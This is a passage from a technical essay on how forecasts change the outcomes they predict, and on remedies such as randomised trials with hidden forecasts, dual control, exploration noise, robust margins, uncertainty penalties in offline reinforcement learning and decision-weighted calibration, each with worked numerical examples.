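A record of forecasts and outcomes can fit two explanations equally well, one in which the forecasts changed the outcomes and one in which they had no effect. Suppose a model forecasts that 40% of a group of patients will deteriorate, and 30% do. The hospital retrains it to forecast 30%, and 35% deteriorate. A constant underlying rate of 50% with a feedback strength β of −0.5 gives exactly these results, since 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 30 and 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 35. A β of zero gives the same results if changes among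 the patients moved the underlying rate to 30% and then to 35%.

If the hospital withdrew the model, the rate would rise to 50% under the explanation with feedback but stay at 35% under the one without it. More rounds of retraining don't show which explanation is right unless, as Hardt notes, something restricts how the environment drifts, because an underlying rate that can change freely can fit any sequence of outcomes.

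*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* explains why checking forecasts only against untreated patients can give biased results. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, but the true risk is 60% for half of them and 20% for the other half. Clinicians recognise the sicker half and treat them. Only 20% of the untreated patients deteriorate, so the model seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two, although its average forecast across all 100 was correct.

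A group with hidden forecasts avoids this problem. The hospital calculates a forecast for every patient but randomly decides whose forecasts clinicians can see. If the average forecast risk of deterioration is 40%, and 35% of the hidden group and 22% of the visible group deteriorate, then the model overestimated the risk by five points, and showing clinicians the forecasts reduced deterioration by 13 points. Changes in patients, coding and general practice affect both groups alike, so they can't explain the difference.

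Clinicians who see forecasts for some patients may change how they treat similar patients whose forecasts are hidden. Researchers can avoid much of this by randomly assigning whole wards, teams or hospitals, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest. But a trial of ten wards with 500 patients each has only ten units to assign, so one unusual ward can distort the result.

Hospitals can also introduce a model at different times, in random order. Suppose the death rate is 20% everywhere before an epidemic, then rises to 21% in hospitals that already use the model and 24% in those still waiting. A before-and-after comparison would associate the model with one extra death per 100 patients, but comparing the two groups of hospitals suggests it prevented three. The order has to be random because hospitals that volunteer to go first may have more staff or better records.

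To measure feedback through retraining, researchers also need to retrain one model on data from hospitals that use its forecasts and another on data from hospitals where the forecasts stay hidden, then compare the two. If they pool the records, treatment in the hospitals that use the forecasts changes the next model for both groups.

In the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm chose boxes even on days when officers received the analyst's map, so its forecasts on those days were hidden from them. Comparing crimes and arrests in the algorithm's boxes between those days and the days when officers saw them would isolate the immediate effect of directing patrols there. Brantingham and colleagues instead compared arrests in the algorithm's boxes with arrests in the analysts' boxes, so their result combines the effect of patrols with differences between the places.

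Such trials can be expensive and take years. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that patients and treatments may change enough in that time that the model needs recalibrating and retesting. Hiding a forecast can also be unethical if doctors already have good evidence that acting on it saves lives. If a hospital system can't start using the model everywhere at once, introducing it in stages weakens that objection, since some patients would have to wait anyway.

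## How well the proposed remedies work

A trial with hidden forecasts can show that a controller does harm, but the operator must still change the controller, its model or its data to fix the problem. A change that corrects one kind of error can leave others in place. For example, randomly varying the actions makes the records more informative but doesn't stop a planner from choosing options that its model overrates.

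### Actions that both regulate and explore

The dosing and pricing controllers described earlier got stuck because they chose each action only for its immediate result. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum proposed dual control, in which the controller also takes into account how much the information gained from each action will improve its later decisions.

Suppose an operator knows that an action of size 1 will move a system's state by 1, but not in which direction, and considers both directions equally likely. The state is 3 and should be 0. The cautious rule u = −b·x/(b² + P) uses the expected response for b, which is the average of 1 and −1, so it gives an action of 0. The operator therefore learns nothing about the direction, and the squared error is 9 at every step.

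A dual controller might try an action of 1 instead. The state moves to 4 or 2, so the expected squared error at the next step is 10. But the move shows which direction the action pushes the state, so the controller can bring the state to 0 one step later. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects the state, a single trial still identifies the right direction 98% of the time.

To calculate the best probe, the controller treats its own uncertainty as part of the state. In Åström's example, b has a normal distribution with variance P, and the noise has variance σ². An action u changes the variance of b to

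σ²P/(σ² + u²P).

With σ² = 1 and P = 4, an action of 0.05 reduces the variance only to 3.96, while an action of 1 reduces it to 0.8. The controller works backwards from the last step to find the action with the lowest expected total loss. At the last step, learning more about b no longer helps, so the cautious action is best. At earlier steps, a larger action can be better because knowing b more accurately reduces later losses.

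Exact dual control is rarely practical. When only b is unknown, Åström reduces the problem to two variables and solves it on a grid of 128 × 128 points. A system with two state variables, one action and six unknown coefficients can require 29 variables: 2 for the state, 6 for the estimates and 21 for their variances and covariances. A grid with ten points per variable would then have 10²⁹ points in total. Åström asks whether neural networks could avoid this problem.

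### The cost of random exploration

A much simpler method is to act on the current model and add random noise to each action. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that this works about as well as any method can for linear systems with quadratic costs. They measure performance by regret, the total cost over T steps minus T times the long-run average cost of the best linear controller, which an engineer who knew the system could have used from the start.

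Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method's regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of steps. If it were exactly 10√T, total regret would be 1,000 after 10,000 steps and 10,000 after a million, so the average per step would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

The method works in rounds, each twice as long as the one before. After an initial period, it refits the model every round, calculates the certainty-equivalent controller, and adds Gaussian noise to its actions. Leaving out constants, noise with variance s costs sτ over a round of τ steps. The squared error in the estimates is about 1/(sτ), so acting on them for τ steps costs about 1/s. The total,

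sτ + 1/s,

is lowest when s = 1/√τ, which gives 2√τ. More noise would cost more than the better estimates save.

No method can do substantially better, because the best controller produces the same data for many different systems, just as u = −0.5x did for different pairs of a and b. To tell these systems apart, a learner has to depart from the best controller and control the system less well while it does so. Doubling the number of actions doubles the regret, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by about 41%.

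Simchowitz and Foster assume that the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and the controller observes the full state and knows the cost function. They also assume the engineer starts with a controller that keeps the system stable. Outside this setting, random exploration can be impractically slow. If an agent can reach an informative state only by choosing the right one of two actions 20 times in a row, random choices will succeed about once in a million attempts.

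Seeking out uncertainty can also be inefficient. In *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), an agent that explored only for uncertainty reduced the uncertainty around its main policy less efficiently than one that explored only for reward. The uncertainty-seeking agent spent some of its trials on unfamiliar behaviour that had little to do with the task.

### When probing is unacceptable

Regret sums losses across patients, so smaller losses for later patients can offset harm to an earlier one. A hospital that added random noise to drug doses would deliberately give some patients doses that their doctors considered wrong. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) name healthcare and industrial automation as fields where an expert has to oversee exploratory actions carefully.

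In a power grid, a single large probe can do more damage than later savings can make up for. Gaussian noise has no upper limit. If a controller adjusts supply every minute and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, the noise will exceed 40 megawatts in either direction about once every 11 days. If one of these large changes disconnects a power line, the grid no longer follows the linear model that the regret theorem assumes.

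Operators can limit the size of random adjustments or make them only in quiet hours, but then the data cover only small adjustments or quiet hours. Choosing at random between options that experts consider equally good, such as two standard doses, is easier to justify, but it provides evidence only about those options.

### Robust margins

An engineer can choose a controller that tolerates the model's errors instead of improving the model. The small-gain condition, which George Zames published in the 1960s, is one way to check whether a controller does this. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, comparing the typical sizes of the output and input over time. When the model is wrong, an action has an unpredicted effect. The controller reacts with another action, which has its own unpredicted effect. If the model error and the controller's reaction are each stable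 on their own, and the product of their gains is below 1, these effects shrink and the loop is stable.

Suppose the model of a server pool is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the controller applies u(t) = −1.5x(t). The worst disturbance alternates between 1 and −1, which makes the state swing between 2 and −2 and the action between 3 and −3. The gain from disturbance to action is therefore 3, so the condition allows unpredicted effects of up to a third of the action.

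If the real effect of an action can differ from the model's prediction by up to 20%, the product is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the loop is stable. At 40% the product is 1.2, and stability is no longer guaranteed. An effect 40% stronger than predicted would multiply the state by 1 − 1.5 × 1.4 = −1.1 at each step, so the swings would grow. An effect 40% weaker would multiply it by 0.1, and the loop would remain stable. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. With the gentler rule u = −x, the reaction has a gain of 1, and the loop stays stable for any error below 100%.

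A loose limit on the model error makes the controller slower than it needs to be. In the Rohrs counterexample, the designer's model left out fast dynamics. If the designer had known the size of the resulting error at every frequency, the small-gain condition would have allowed a fixed gain k₂ of up to about 17, almost exactly the true maximum. If the designer had known only that the error never exceeded 120%, the condition would have allowed a k₂ of only 2.5, and the loop would have responded about a sixth as fast.

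Learned predictors rarely come with a limit on their error that holds for every signal the control loop can produce. Test error is an average over recorded cases, so a network with an average error of 5% on test data could be wrong by 200% in a state that the data don't contain. If people react to the controller, the limit has to cover their reactions too.

For linear systems, Simchowitz and Foster show that an engineer with estimates of the coefficients and an upper limit on their errors, which statistics can supply, can check whether the certainty-equivalent controller will stabilise the real system. But the guarantee requires small errors. When a = b = 1 and the cost is x² + u², the simplest version of their theorem covers errors of only up to about 0.0017 in each coefficient.

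### Penalties on uncertain predictions

Even when there is no reliable limit on the model's error, a controller can estimate where the model is likely to be wrong and avoid those situations. Two methods from 2020 do this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from recorded data without trying new actions.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the predicted reward r with

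r − λu,

where u is the model's estimated uncertainty about the result of an action and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an unfamiliar plan has a predicted value of 100 and an uncertainty of 40, while a familiar plan has a predicted value of 80 and an uncertainty of 5. With λ = 1 the scores are 60 and 75, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. With λ = 0.5 they are 80 and 77.5, and it chooses the unfamiliar one.

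Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised value can't exceed its real value. But the required λ can be very large. It is 99 when rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the model then assigned just 1% of the probability to the wrong next states, the penalty would cancel almost all of the highest possible reward.

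In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand. They estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately to make the same predictions. Each network also predicts a standard deviation, and u is the largest of these. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, divides situations into known and unknown. A plan that enters an unknown situation stops there and receives a large penalty, whereas MOPO's agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar situations. MOReL's guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy in known situations. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a model that misplaces 0.1% of the probability in those situations can overrate a plan by nearly 20, when the highest possible value is 100.

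On 2020 benchmarks, MOPO scored higher on average than the algorithm it modifies in 11 of 12 simulated robot tasks, and MOReL achieved the best results of its time in 12 of 20. These scores don't show how the methods compare with current ones, but they suggest that a penalty can help. MOPO did poorly on some narrow datasets. On one walking task it scored 17.8, while a method that stayed close to the recorded behaviour scored 81.3.

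### Uncertainty estimates under optimisation

A planner that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty will favour plans whose errors the uncertainty estimate misses. Suppose a model overrates each of 1,000 worthless plans by 10. The ensemble reports an uncertainty of 12 for 990 of them and 1 for the other ten. With λ = 1, the 990 plans score −2 and the ten score 9. If the only familiar plan is worth 5, the planner will choose one of the ten, even though the uncertainty estimate exceeded the error for 99% of the worthless plans. The optimizer's curse therefore affects the uncertainty estimate as well as the forecast.

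*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true, and proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies. Under a weaker definition, the paper derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid exploitation.

Recent measurements suggest that disagreement between the models in an ensemble indicates prediction error most reliably near the training data, where it is least needed. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with error for behaviour close to the training data. For random actions, the correlation was 0.027, too small to show any relation. *Beyond Conservatism* likewise found that larger disagreement generally meant larger error near an expert's data, but that the relation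 was weaker and less regular further away.

Other researchers are more optimistic about uncertainty estimates. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that model error outside the training data is typically highly correlated with estimated uncertainty. *RENEW* (2026) argues that exploitation of model errors is concentrated where uncertainty is high, and in its maze experiments the models' uncertainty was high where they made mistakes. But a good correlation across many states doesn't rule out a few errors with low estimated uncertainty, which a planner will exploit.

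An ensemble can also rank its errors well and still underestimate their size. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes an ensemble for training a policy to control a real robot. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model on recordings of a four-legged robot. In forecasts of up to 100 steps, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its error. But only 4.6% of the true values were within one standard deviation of the forecast, instead of the expected 68%.

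One reason is that the released code averages the five networks' predictions at each step and gives all five the average as their next starting point, so the error accumulates but the disagreement doesn't. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The networks also have most of their structure in common, which limits how much they can disagree.

A larger λ can correct an uncertainty estimate that is too small by a constant factor, but not one whose shortfall grows with the length of the forecast. MOPO's theory needs only the error of each step, but Singh found that the disagreement was too small for single steps as well. The study covers one robot and ten 20-second recordings. Singh didn't train a policy, so the study doesn't show how much the underestimate reduces performance.

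In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) measured how penalising ensemble disagreement affected behaviour. A simulated robot had to cross a 10 by 10 metre area with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using only a laser scanner to detect them. It collided in 26% of trials without a penalty and 34% with the largest penalty, with 200 trials in each condition. The robot avoided places where its model was unsure, but those weren't necessarily the places where it might hit something.

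Replacing the penalty with one based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1%, while a network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%. Wang recommends checking in advance whether a proposed warning signal predicts actual harm. Ensemble disagreement would have failed this check. Wang limits the conclusion to systems that the controller only partly observes and in which costs jump, as in a collision. Uncertainty penalties work better in smooth, fully observed systems.

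A penalty can also make the rewards a model predicts more realistic by lowering them. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot with several values of λ. Higher values narrowed the gap between the rewards in the learned model and in the simulator, but also reduced the reward in the learned model.

A controller that avoids unfamiliar actions collects no data about them, which limits what the operator can learn by retraining on new data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a set of policies with different degrees of caution, then choosing among them based on the current state once the controller can interact with the real system.

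### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

A forecast can be right on average and still make the chosen plan look better than it is. Suppose a battery owner plans to sell 10 megawatt-hours of electricity on windy days and 1 on calm days, which are equally common. The model forecasts a price of $60 for both. The actual price averages $55 on windy days and $65 on calm ones, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. But it overstates revenue by $50 on windy days and understates it by $5 on calm days, so the owner overestimates revenue by an average of $22.50 a day.

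To find this bias, the owner has to multiply each forecast error by the quantity the plan sells, then average the results. If the plan sells nothing, an error in the price forecast doesn't affect its value. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Victor Preciado, November 2026) applies this test to controllers that plan several steps ahead. It weights each error by the sensitivity of the chosen plan's value to that forecast.

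Preciado tested the idea in a simulation where a controller commits to a six-step plan before it can observe whether conditions are dangerous. The forecaster used one signal to predict the probability of danger and ignored the system's position and velocity, which also mattered. Its forecasts were close to calibrated, with an average gap of about half a percentage point between predicted and actual rates of danger, but the quantity the controller was minimizing came out about 4% higher than predicted.

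Two corrections used the same 10,000 records and had the same number of adjustable parameters. The decision-weighted correction used the plan's sensitivity to the forecast. The generic correction used the signal, position and velocity, and had no information about the controller.

| Forecasts used | Reduction in expected cost | Share of possible saving | Risk of breaking a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
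| Original | none | none | 6.21% |
| Decision-weighted correction | 2.590% | 77.4% | 5.36% |
| Generic correction | 3.239% | 96.8% | 6.05% |

The possible saving is what a controller with the true probabilities would save. When Preciado drew new records and refitted both corrections 200 times, the generic correction had the lower cost every time. This shows that weighting errors by their effect on the plan can reveal a bias that raises costs without being the best way to remove it. It doesn't show that the generic correction is better in general, because that correction's inputs were well matched to the formula that generated the simulated danger.

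Both corrections reduced costs but made ordinary calibration worse, so an engineer who looked only at calibration would have rejected them. However, in a control test where the original forecasts were already exact, the decision-weighted correction raised the expected cost in all 200 refits.

The study used synthetic data and gives no guarantee for a closed loop. Preciado's method can check whether a forecaster remains reliable when some situations become more common, but only if the probabilities of the outcomes in each situation stay the same, so it doesn't cover a controller that changes them. Even an accurate value for the chosen plan doesn't rule out a better plan.

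### Matching remedies to errors

An operator may need several remedies, because a loop can have several kinds of error. A server pool that forecasts traffic instead of load avoids most of the feedback on its forecasts, but it can still choose a pool size that seems better than it is. The table groups the remedies by the kind of error each mainly addresses.

| Route of error | Remedy | Evidence | Cost or way of failing |
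|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing overrated options | Shrink estimates towards a prior | Proof and simulations | A wrong prior gives a wrong correction |
| Choosing overrated options | Weight calibration by the decision | One synthetic study | A generic correction saved more |
| Entering unfamiliar states | Penalise or block uncertain plans | Proof if the uncertainty estimate is large enough; mixed simulations | Misses confident errors and rejects good new options |
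| Entering unfamiliar states | Robust margins | Proof if the model error has a known limit | Slower control; learned models rarely have such a limit |
| Entering unfamiliar states | Limit each change of controller | Proof for linear systems | Slower improvement; depends on a good estimate of the stability margin |
| Entering unfamiliar states | Keep learning in bounded steps | Simulation of one joint | The wrong learning rate makes control worse |
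| Entering unfamiliar states | Ask an expert about the states the policy reaches | Proof and game experiments | Needs an expert and a safe place to fail |
| Changing the outcome | Forecast exogenous variables | A company's design, tested on past data | Fails if actions do affect those variables |
| Changing the outcome | Forecast the result of each action | Proof and worked examples | Needs data on every action and careful scoring |
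| Retraining on shaped records | Regularise retraining | Proof | Biases the forecasts |
| Retraining on shaped records | Reweight the records | Proof and simulations | Fails where the controller never acts |
| Retraining on shaped records | Add random variation to actions | Matching upper and lower limits on regret for linear systems | Probing can harm people or equipment |
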